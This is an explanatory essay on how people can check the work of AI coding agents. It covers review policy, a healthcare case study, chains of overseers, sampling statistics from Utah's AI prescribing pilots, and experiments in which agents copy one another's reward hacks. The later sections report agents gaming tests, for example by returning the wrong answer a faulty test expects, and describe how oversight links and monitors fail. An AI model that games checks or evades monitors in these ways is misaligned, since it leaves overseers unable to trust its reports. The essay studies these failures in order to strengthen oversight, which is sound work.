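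Human reviewers miss many faults too. Monperrus cites a Microsoft study concluding that code reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. Supporting the premise requires comparing people and agents on the same faults, which Monperrus's paper doesn't do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares people's and agents' suggestions in real projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions but only 16.6% of agents', and the agents' adopted suggestions made the code longer and more complex. These figures don't show which suggestions were right, because developers may find it easier to ignore a tool than a colleague.

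Monperrus would reduce missed faults by requiring several independent agents to agree. Agents can also fix what they find, run the tests and repeat. But repetition removes only the faults that some check can detect. Suppose an agent is improving the shop's search function, and a script scores each version by counting relevant results but mistakenly includes duplicates. The agent may then make the search return more and more duplicates, which raises the score every round while all the tests pass.

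People are likely to investigate a disappointing score but accept a good one, so errors that make results look better tend to last longest. A shop's customers would eventually complain about the duplicates, but in AI safety research a similar error could make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer might release it before anyone found the mistake. A person who reads the script might also miss the error, but can at least compare the script with what it is supposed to measure.

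### Does a human reader add any assurance?

Monperrus argues that checking agent-written code properly takes too much effort, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. A survey by Wu and colleagues supports this, with half of the developers saying they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

Poor human review could be a reason to make review easier instead of abolishing it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that agents produce evidence suited to the task and to the person checking the work. They define verifiability as how often a person's verdict on an agent's work agrees with the correct verdict, so a long explanation that persuades people to accept faulty code makes the work less verifiable.

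The agent might show a preview of a web page, or summarize each step of a program that prepares data, including how it handles missing values. Wang and colleagues are less enthusiastic about tests that the agent writes together with the code, because a person has to check those as well. They also find that agents' solutions on SWE-bench are consistently longer than the human originals, which makes them harder to verify.

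The before-and-after videos made by OpenAI's agents are evidence of this kind, and watching them is much faster than reading 670 lines. However, the agent chooses what to film. A video of the shop's checkout page would show free delivery on a 50-euro order, but not the invoice that adds a delivery fee. Wang and colleagues propose this approach without testing it, so how much it would improve people's verdicts is unknown.

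In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley agrees with Monperrus that people should stop inspecting code line by line, but thinks Monperrus underestimates what is left for them to do. Agents check code against a specification, and somebody has to decide whether the specification is what people want. Crosley runs several AI reviewers, and in each of two blog posts an AI reviewer found a factual overstatement, but Crosley had to decide what an accurate version would say. An agent could perhaps have suggested one, but it would still have needed to know what the author meant to claim.

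### Is routine review too expensive?

Monperrus cites research finding that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and that code authors often wait more than a day for comments. As agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find, but human review still takes as much time.

Human review does prevent fewer faults as agents catch more of them. If agents catch 50 of 100 faults and a person catches 40% of the rest, the person prevents 20 faults. If agents catch 90, the same person prevents only 4. Monperrus asserts that human review is already no longer worthwhile but doesn't estimate the number of faults or the harm they do. Preventing four faults may be worth a person's time in a payment system even if it isn't in a hobby project. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Böckeler classes AI review among the slower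 checks, with results that can vary between runs.

Many projects already work without recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and the other 16% had a recorded human review. The share that humans actually reviewed is probably higher, since maintainers can read a change without commenting.

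In *SCOPE*, Greiler proposes matching the amount of review to the change. Before anyone writes code, the team judges the change's risk and its alignment need, meaning how much colleagues have to know about it or coordinate over it. The team records how closely it wants to check the change and can revise this later. Greiler co-wrote the Microsoft study that Monperrus cites, but doesn't conclude that people should leave routine review to agents altogether.

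SCOPE has four stages. In the initial review, the team discusses the task or plan. Agents, the developer responsible for the code, and independent colleagues can then each review the code. The table applies SCOPE to some invented changes to the online shop.

| Change | Risk | Alignment need | Possible stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | Low | Low | Initial, agent |
| Rename a function that every team uses | Low | High | Initial, agent, independent |
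| Change a script that deletes old accounts | High | Low | Initial, agent, developer |
| Change how the shop stores card numbers | High | High | All four |

Greiler and Monperrus differ most in the second row. An agent could safely rename the function on its own, but colleagues who didn't know about the change would be confused when they next looked for the old name.

The model depends on the team's first judgement of risk. A team would probably have rated the delivery fix as low risk, and might not have remembered the invoice program. Greiler lets teams change the rating at every stage, but somebody has to find a reason to. In a first evaluation, several teams thought two or three stages would be enough for many changes. Greiler is still developing the model and doesn't report how many faults it catches.

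### Knowing the code and answering for it

Monperrus names team awareness as a purpose of review but does not argue separately that agents can provide it. Under the proposal, agents would pass on knowledge by writing explanations when they merge a change. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison also quotes, argues that some of the friction in software work is useful. A developer who wanted to change a colleague's code used to have to read it and ask questions, and this showed them both whether they still agreed on how the program worked. Fung's team now asks Claude about a change before asking its author, which is quicker but helps only people who know they have a question.

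When a colleague replaced the tool that connected Codex to the application, Lopopolo didn't know and noticed no difference as he went on using Codex. The team now holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely so that its members know the current state of the project. That is about 9% of an eight-hour day, close to the share of time that Monperrus says developers spend on review. The team merges far more changes than most, so it may still be saving time overall, but keeping people informed takes a substantial amount of time.

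A meeting can't as easily replace the accountability that human review provides. Monperrus acknowledges that automatic approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm, but argues that ethical questions belong in product planning and in monitoring after release. That may work for a planned feature, such as a new way of tracking customers, but it works less well when an agent adds the tracking while doing another task, because nobody raised the question during planning and monitoring begins only after release.

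Böckeler notes that human developers know their name is on a change, while agents have no comparable social accountability. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects' policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

A person can be accountable for code without having read it. Lopopolo compares himself to a technical leader with 500 people, who can't check every change either. But that leader relies on engineers who are each responsible for their own part and can warn of a problem because they don't want to be blamed for it. When agents do that work, seven engineers are responsible for all of it.

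## Checking the agents that do the checking

OpenAI's engineers chose not to read their agents' code before merging it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform operator who had little choice, since she had no formal training in software engineering. Agents wrote her code and other agents reviewed it. Much of what she knew about the platform came from tests, monitors and reviews, several of which turned out to be misleading.

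The platform supports a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. It also controls access to records, makes backups and runs audits. The operator could check whether a page worked by trying it, but she could not tell whether a backup was usable. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

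### How the operator ran the work

The operator did not plan her workflow in advance. She added to it as failures exposed its weaknesses, until a typical change went through six steps:

1. The coding agent reads a rulebook, the current lists of tasks and problems, and instructions for recurring jobs, because each session starts fresh.
2. The operator describes the feature she wants, then approves or revises the agent's proposed approach.
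3. The agent writes the code, and the change has to pass the project's tests.
4. A second agent, which has no access to the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
5. The operator tries the change in staging, a private copy of the platform.
6. She decides whether it goes live.

She could also start broader audits, in which new agents inspected whole parts of the system for problems the normal reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, she used a council of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each answered the same brief without seeing the others' answers, and she weighed their recommendations, reasons and risks.

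The operator kept the decisions with lasting effects. She chose what to build, accepted or rejected plans, and approved every release. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep, since one bad lesson can affect all later work. The system's design and file permissions prevented agents from accessing real patient data, so she did not have to decide whether an agent could see it.

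Her final approval was a better check on some changes than on others. If an agent changed the appointment calendar, she could book an appointment in staging and look at the result. If it changed the backups, she could see little for herself, so she had to rely on what the agents and monitors reported.

### Four failures that the checks hid or caused

Several monitors were supposed to watch the backups, but they checked only that intermediate events had happened, not that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might confirm that the backup program started and wrote a file, even if nobody could restore any records from it. A more direct check is to restore the backup on a separate machine and look up some records.

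Agents often write checks that miss failures. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs for five kinds of task, such as playing an arcade game or adding and removing servers as demand changed. The agents also wrote checks to run alongside the programs. The researchers then changed the environment so that programs which had worked well began to fail. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. In three of those four, a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever a program succeeded less than half as often as usual missed only 7% to 9%.

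The agents could usually repair the failures their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 161 of 169 such failures. In one game, Codex's checks missed 69% of failures under the standard instructions, but only 6% when Codex was told that it would be called back only if a check broke. Three open models still missed at least 84% with the same explanation, so better instructions may not be enough for every model.

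The second failure was an audit that stopped running without producing an error. Anyone who assumes that no report means no problems will mistake a stopped audit for a clean one. It is safer to expect a report at a set time and raise an alarm if none arrives.

Even a report that arrives on time may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a verification service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read them only partially. In 74 cases, the tool had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why.

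The third failure was a pass rate that counted only the checks that returned a result. Suppose a system has 100 checks, of which 76 pass, 4 fail and 20 crash. The report would give a pass rate of 76 out of 80, or 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks passed. If the four failing checks crashed too, the reported rate would rise to 100%. To prevent this, the report has to start from a list of all the checks that should have run.

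The last failure did the most damage. A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Ferris and Bonilla don't describe the work, but if a monitor restarted any job that took more than 30 minutes, for example, a two-hour payroll run would never finish. A limit on repeated repairs would contain the damage, much as Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after blocking three actions in a row.

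Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these failures, and each can be used as a question about any check. The table applies them to a hypothetical nightly check of whether the online shop's invoices charge the right delivery fee.

| Question | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure the intended outcome? | The invoice program ran without errors | The fee on each invoice matches the fee shown at checkout |
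| Is there evidence that it ran? | No alarm arrived | A report arrives by 6 a.m., or an alarm goes off |
| Are missing results visible? | "100% of compared orders match" | "940 of 1,000 orders compared, all match, 60 unreadable" |
| How much harm can a wrong result do? | The check issues refunds by itself | The check sends the developer a list |

### Breaking the code on purpose

The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had good reason, at least for tests that agents write themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed a set of hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages. Passing the agent's own tests was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the code would pass the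 hidden ones.

The operator checked whether a test worked by having the original fault recreated and confirming that the test failed. In the delivery example, the developer would change "50 or more" back to "more than 50" and run the new test on an order of exactly 50 euros. If the test still passed, it would not be detecting the fault, whatever its name suggested. Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, where a program makes many small changes to the code and counts how many the tests detect.

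This method suits someone who can't read code, because she only has to see a test fail when it should. But it covers only faults that someone thinks to recreate. The test for a 50-euro order would pass this trial and still miss the wrong fee on the invoice.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) indicates how much such trials can miss. The researchers built tasks for agents, each with an automatic checker, and first confirmed that a correct solution passed and that doing nothing failed. This removed 349 candidates in 1,451 rounds. A review of what each checker rewarded then rejected another 638, more than half of those that had passed the first trial. In 565 rounds the review found a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work, and in 323 the checker did not evaluate the requested outcome. The reviewer may have been wrong about some of these, but a checker can tell a correct solution from no solution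 and still accept a bad one.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with outside security standards that nobody had consulted while building them. The standards were three widely used lists of common software weaknesses and the relevant parts of the US rules on protecting health data. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%, which is a good result for an operator without software training who mostly added checks after something had gone wrong.

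The overlap doesn't show that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The other 15 items could include a serious weakness, and an item counts as covered if a check addresses it, even if that check would miss a real attack. As the stopped audit shows, a check can also be on the list without running. The standards are public, so the models may have learned them in training. That would make the overlap weaker evidence that the workflow itself led to the right checks.

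### From assistants to a chain of overseers

When the operator doubted one agent's work, she often had another agent check it. She then had to judge what the second agent had examined and how far to trust its verdict. This is harder when the AI is more capable than its supervisors, because a person may be unable to judge the last reviewer's work at all. One proposed answer is a chain in which people oversee a system they can check, that system helps oversee a somewhat stronger one, and so on.

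The idea goes back to two proposals from 2018 for training AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes one of them, iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The researchers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can handle harder parts, so the person can use them to answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

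One of the five test tasks amounts to finding where a card ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle. To find the card's position after 40 shuffles, the model first works out where the card is after 20, then where a card starting from that position would be after another 20. So a model that has learned to answer for 20 shuffles can produce its own training examples for 40.

The method solved all five tasks almost as quickly as training on the correct answers. However, a short program rather than a person split up the problems, so the experiment doesn't show that people can do this with real problems. Accuracy also fell slightly from one level to the next, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers at the level below.

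*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, which OpenAI later used to train CriticGPT, a second model learns to predict how people would rate an agent's work, and the agent is trained to get high ratings from that model. In the recursive version, agents trained earlier help people rate the work. For example, a person rating a long fantasy novel could use one agent to summarize the plot and another to check the grammar. The paper compares this to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams.

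Their proposal assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and it requires people to split the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out. If nobody assesses whether the novel's characters behave consistently, the next agent may neglect consistency and still get high ratings. The healthcare platform's pass rate had a similar gap, because checks that returned nothing did not affect the score.

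Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next or can be corrected along the way. Later experiments in which models trained larger models gave conflicting results. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used a filter to discard a small model's less reliable answers before a larger model learned from the rest. When each trained model then taught the next, the gains accumulated, and the chain did better than a single step from the smallest model to the largest. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which used a different training method, chains peaked about 1 to 3 percentage points below direct training, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Filtering out errors at every step may explain some of the difference. Neither study tested what happens when a model tries to deceive its overseer.

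### How long should the chain be?

A chain of overseers works only if every link does. If each of five links independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Using fewer links avoids some of this loss, but each overseer then has to supervise a system much more capable than itself.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this trade-off with Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. A player who is 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one. In the simplest version of the model, overseers and the systems they oversee improve equally with general ability. Each link then succeeds with probability

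*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400)),

and the whole chain succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Here *g* is the total gap in ability, *n* is the number of links, and *a* is the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally capable. The advantage depends on the task. It is large if deception is difficult to hide, and negative if it is easy to hide.

The table uses a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 712, chosen so that each of five links succeeds 95% of the time.

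| Links | Gap at each link | Each link succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 500 | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 333 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 200 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 100 | 97% | 75% |
| 20 | 50 | 98% | 65% |

The first few links help a great deal because they reduce the capability gap to one each overseer can manage. Further links mostly add opportunities to fail. In this example, an overseer would fail 1.6% of the time even against a system no more capable than itself, and that risk accumulates over twenty links. If the task favours the system under oversight, one link is best because no overseer in the chain is likely to succeed.

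Engels and colleagues estimated real values from four games in which one language model tried to deceive or outmanoeuvre another, measuring how well models of different ability did on each side. They then calculated the best chain for a gap of 400 points. Its success rate was between 9.4% and 13.5% in three of the games and 51.7% in the fourth, a debate with a judge, though a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Their blog summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success quickly falls towards zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points.

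These percentages are rough. The researchers measured only single links and calculated the rest. The models they list have ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so even the 400-point gap goes beyond what they observed. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were deceptive because the researchers instructed them to be. An ordinary coding agent that makes an honest mistake should be easier to supervise than one trying to hide something.

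The general pattern is probably more useful than the exact rates. In three of the games, gains in general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so better models would make oversight easier. The exception was the game about faults hidden in code, where they helped the opponent more. Stronger models were more likely to hide a fault that worked, but those faults were no harder to detect than weaker models' faults.

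### Do the links fail independently?

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the outcome at one link doesn't affect the chances at another. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink.

If the links in a chain tend to fail in the same cases, the chain succeeds more often than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests. Suppose each of five links fails 5% of the time. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if the links always fail in the same cases. If their failures are independent, it succeeds 77% of the time, which is close to the worst case of 75%, where no two links ever fail in the same case.

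The chain is less reliable if a small flaw at one link weakens the next. An overseer with a minor fault might pass its own check and then do its job less well. If the success rates at successive links were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the whole chain would succeed only 44% of the time.

Dependence also does harm when several reviewers check the same work, as with the testers who tended to miss the same dangerous commands as auto mode's classifier. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would both miss a fault only 4% of the time if their misses were unrelated. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering for reviewers with a common weakness, such as the same underlying model. If a share *γ* of faults gets past all of them for a common reason, and each separately misses a share *q* of the rest, then the share that *k* reviewers miss is

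*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *qᵏ*.

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and half of those misses have a common cause, all reviewers miss the same 10% of faults (*γ*), and each independently misses about 11% of the rest (*q*). Two reviewers together then miss 11% of all faults and three miss 10%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot lower the rate below 10%. A chain of five links with two such reviewers at each would succeed 55% of the time, compared with 82% if their misses were unrelated.

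On the healthcare platform, Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the broader audits. Ferris and Bonilla accept that these models may have shared blind spots. Starting the reviewer in a new conversation does not remove them. Only the council included models from other companies, and the operator reserved it for difficult decisions.

Adding reviewer models from other companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, but so do accurate models, which people would choose as reviewers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between model families than within them (0.26 against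 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the models having different developers.

In the healthcare case, the clearest dependence was the operator's reliance on reports from the layer below her, largely regardless of which model did the checking. A wrong report could mislead her however careful she was. If the pass rate was 95% because missing checks had been left out of the calculation, she couldn't tell from the number. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes this point formally for stacks of AI judges. A judge that sees only what the previous judge passes on can't recover details that the previous one left out. A stronger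 model at the top of the stack would have the same problem.

People's verdicts aren't automatically independent of a machine's either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this independence has to be measured in each case, and that the way a team organizes its reviews can easily destroy it. The operator's judgement was most independent when she bypassed the reports, by trying a feature in staging or by seeing a test fail on a fault she knew was there.

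The case can't show how strongly the failures were related, because nobody counted how often each check missed something. It also involved models of broadly similar ability, not a series of ever stronger ones. A team could get the missing counts by recreating faults. Suppose it plants 100 faults, and the reviewing agent and the audit each miss 20. If their misses are unrelated, about 4 faults should get past both. If 11 do, the second check adds much less protection than its own catch rate suggests, and the team can look at what those 11 faults have in common.

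## Checking a sample of the work

A supervisor who can't review everything can review a sample and use it to judge the rest. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

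Patients answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles with a phone. In 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
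2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any hard stops, which are rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a person. A company that misses a target does not advance, however long it has waited.

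From the second stage on, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before any physician sees it. The main limit on the harm is that the AI can prescribe only a short list of low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It can't order pills, hormones or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It also has to turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

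A patient given the wrong cream will most likely have irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve. Nolla checks in with patients every week and refers them to a clinician if they aren't getting better, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The drug list helps less with a missed diagnosis, because a harmless cream can still delay treatment for something more serious.

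Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then goes back to full review. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and its partners lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of all results is faulty, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. If the reviewer recognizes every fault, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

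*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true fault rate were higher than this, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. In that sense, a reviewer who finds no faults can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Random checks, all clean | Fault rate could still be | Faulty results per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
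| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A team that checks 60 of 10,000 results and finds no faults could still have almost 500 faulty ones, a fault rate of about 5%. Finding no faults in 60 of 1,000 results gives nearly the same upper limit on the fault rate, because the limit depends mostly on the number of checks and very little on the total. Checking a fixed percentage therefore gives very different assurance at different volumes. If Nolla's AI writes 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is 10 checks, and the fault rate could be as high as 26% even if all 10 are correct. At 5,000 prescriptions a month, the same percentage is 500 checks, and if all are correct, the limit falls to 0.6%.

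Rare harms are hard to rule out at any stage of the pilot. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Requiring zero serious adverse events can't rule out a risk of that size, so the pilot's safety depends more on the drug list than on the number of reviews.

The AI could also meet the 95% agreement target by luck. If physicians disagreed with 8% of its prescriptions in the long run, there would still be about an 18% chance that they disagreed with 5 or fewer of the first 100.

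All of this assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the work they check. If they catch only a share *s*, the limit rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*), so 500 clean reviews by someone who misses half the faults give a limit of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. The result also applies only to the system the reviewers checked. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that a company may later make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny. The count of clean reviews should arguably restart from zero after a major update.

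### 250 checks for each group of drugs

Utah has some results from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. After five months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases.

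Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target under the first count but meet it under the second. The second count is lenient because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some that the first had approved. Nolla's first stage avoids this by having two physicians review every prescription. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, which come from a small sample, and the state has started an independent review.

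The state originally allowed Doctronic to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 for each group of drugs. If a group made up 4% of prescriptions, only about 10 of the original 250 would have come from it, and 10 clean checks leave room for a fault rate as high as 26%. With 250 clean checks in the group, the limit is 1.2%.

### Random checks, risky work and referrals

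Random sampling is the only usual method that gives a fair estimate of the overall fault rate. The reviewer should draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that nobody can take extra care with the work that will be checked. But the sample will contain mostly ordinary work. Suppose the online shop's agents make 10,000 changes, of which 500 affect payments. A sample of 100 would include about 5 payment changes, too few to learn much about the changes that could do the most damage.

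The developer could instead check 50 of the payment changes and 50 of the others. To estimate the overall fault rate from this sample, each fault has to count for all the changes it represents. If the developer finds 2 faults in the payment changes, where they checked 1 in 10, these stand for about 20. One fault among the others, where they checked 1 in 190, stands for about 190. The estimate is 210 faults in 10,000, or 2.1%, while simply dividing 3 by 100 would give 3%. (With only three faults, either figure is very rough.)

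Weighting by risk fails when somebody misjudges the risk, as a team probably would have done with the delivery fix.

Agents can also refer doubtful cases to a person. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. In 1,000 cases, that is 193 justified referrals and 87 unnecessary ones. The AI recommended renewal in the other 720, and physicians wanted more information in about 65 of these. If all 65 needed a person, the AI referred 75% of the cases that did. If only the 22 or so that neither physician approved needed one, it referred 90%.

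Referral can't catch the remaining cases, because the AI found no reason to refer them. Once full review ends, a 10% sample would include only about 2 to 7 of them. An unnecessary referral takes up a physician's time but does little harm, and Utah's regulators call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, says the company can tune the AI to approve more. That would save physicians' time but could also prevent some justified referrals, which only checks on unreferred cases would reveal.

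Nolla's third stage combines a sample, referrals and side effects reported by patients. Each can catch problems the others miss, although a patient whose treatment does nothing may stop using it without telling anyone.

### How one agent's cheat spreads to others

The formulas above assume that faults occur independently, but agents that work together can copy faults from each other. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

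Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told the agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code anyway or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

Vaid looked for cheats with a program that flagged suspicious code. Models that weren't told which condition an agent was in then read everything it flagged and a random 10% of the rest.

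Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. When Vaid varied the number of cheats in the record, a single cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

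Some agents cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. In many real projects, an automatic check does decide which code is accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, this time without labels. One agent in each network was planted to cheat. In networks where nobody posted warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from planting that one agent, Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated, so other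 causes may explain part of the gap. The effect was at least as large in the team experiments, where Vaid controlled what agents saw.

The setting made cheating unusually tempting, since no honest solution could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a team can't tell from which company made a model whether its agents will copy cheats. How far cheating spreads may also depend on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

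### Rejected work that other agents can still read

Rejecting a piece of work in the review loop keeps it out of the product, but other agents may still read it. Most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 (34%) cheated.

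It is hard to tell how many of those 59 cheated because of what they saw. The 34% is well above the 7% for agents working alone, but below the 44% for lone agents who knew how acceptance worked. The experiments on labels give clearer evidence that rejection helps, because agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat when the record showed it as accepted than when it didn't. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the working code available to copy.

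For example, an agent in the online shop might make a failing test pass by charging no delivery fee for the one order number the test uses. If the developer notices and closes the pull request, the test still fails, and the next agent assigned to it may find the closed pull request while looking for earlier attempts. The developer should therefore correct the test if it is wrong, and could also delete the rejected code. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the cheating from spreading. OpenAI's Symphony already deletes a rejected change and starts over, though for other reasons.

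Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

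This is a problem for any team that reviews only a sample, because most work is accepted before anyone reads it, if anyone ever does. A reviewer who discovers cheating a week later can only reverse the acceptance. In Vaid's experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. A team could also label unreviewed work "merged, not reviewed", although nobody has tested whether agents would treat that differently from "accepted".

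### When 150 checks are worth 15

Copying also affects how much a sample reveals. Suppose 100 teams of agents each produce 100 results, and 200 of the 10,000 results are faulty. The faults may be spread evenly across the teams or, if agents copy each other, make up all the results from two teams. The table shows the chance that a reviewer with time for 150 checks misses every fault.

| How the reviewer picks 150 results | Faults scattered | Faults in two teams |
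|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten from each of 15 random teams | 5% | 72% |
| One or two from every team | 5% | 0% |

Checking ten results from each of 15 teams saves time, because a reviewer who has learned how a team's code works can check its results quickly. But if each team's results are either all good or all bad, the reviewer learns no more from ten checks per team than from one. Even if every checked result is good, up to 18% of all teams could be bad.

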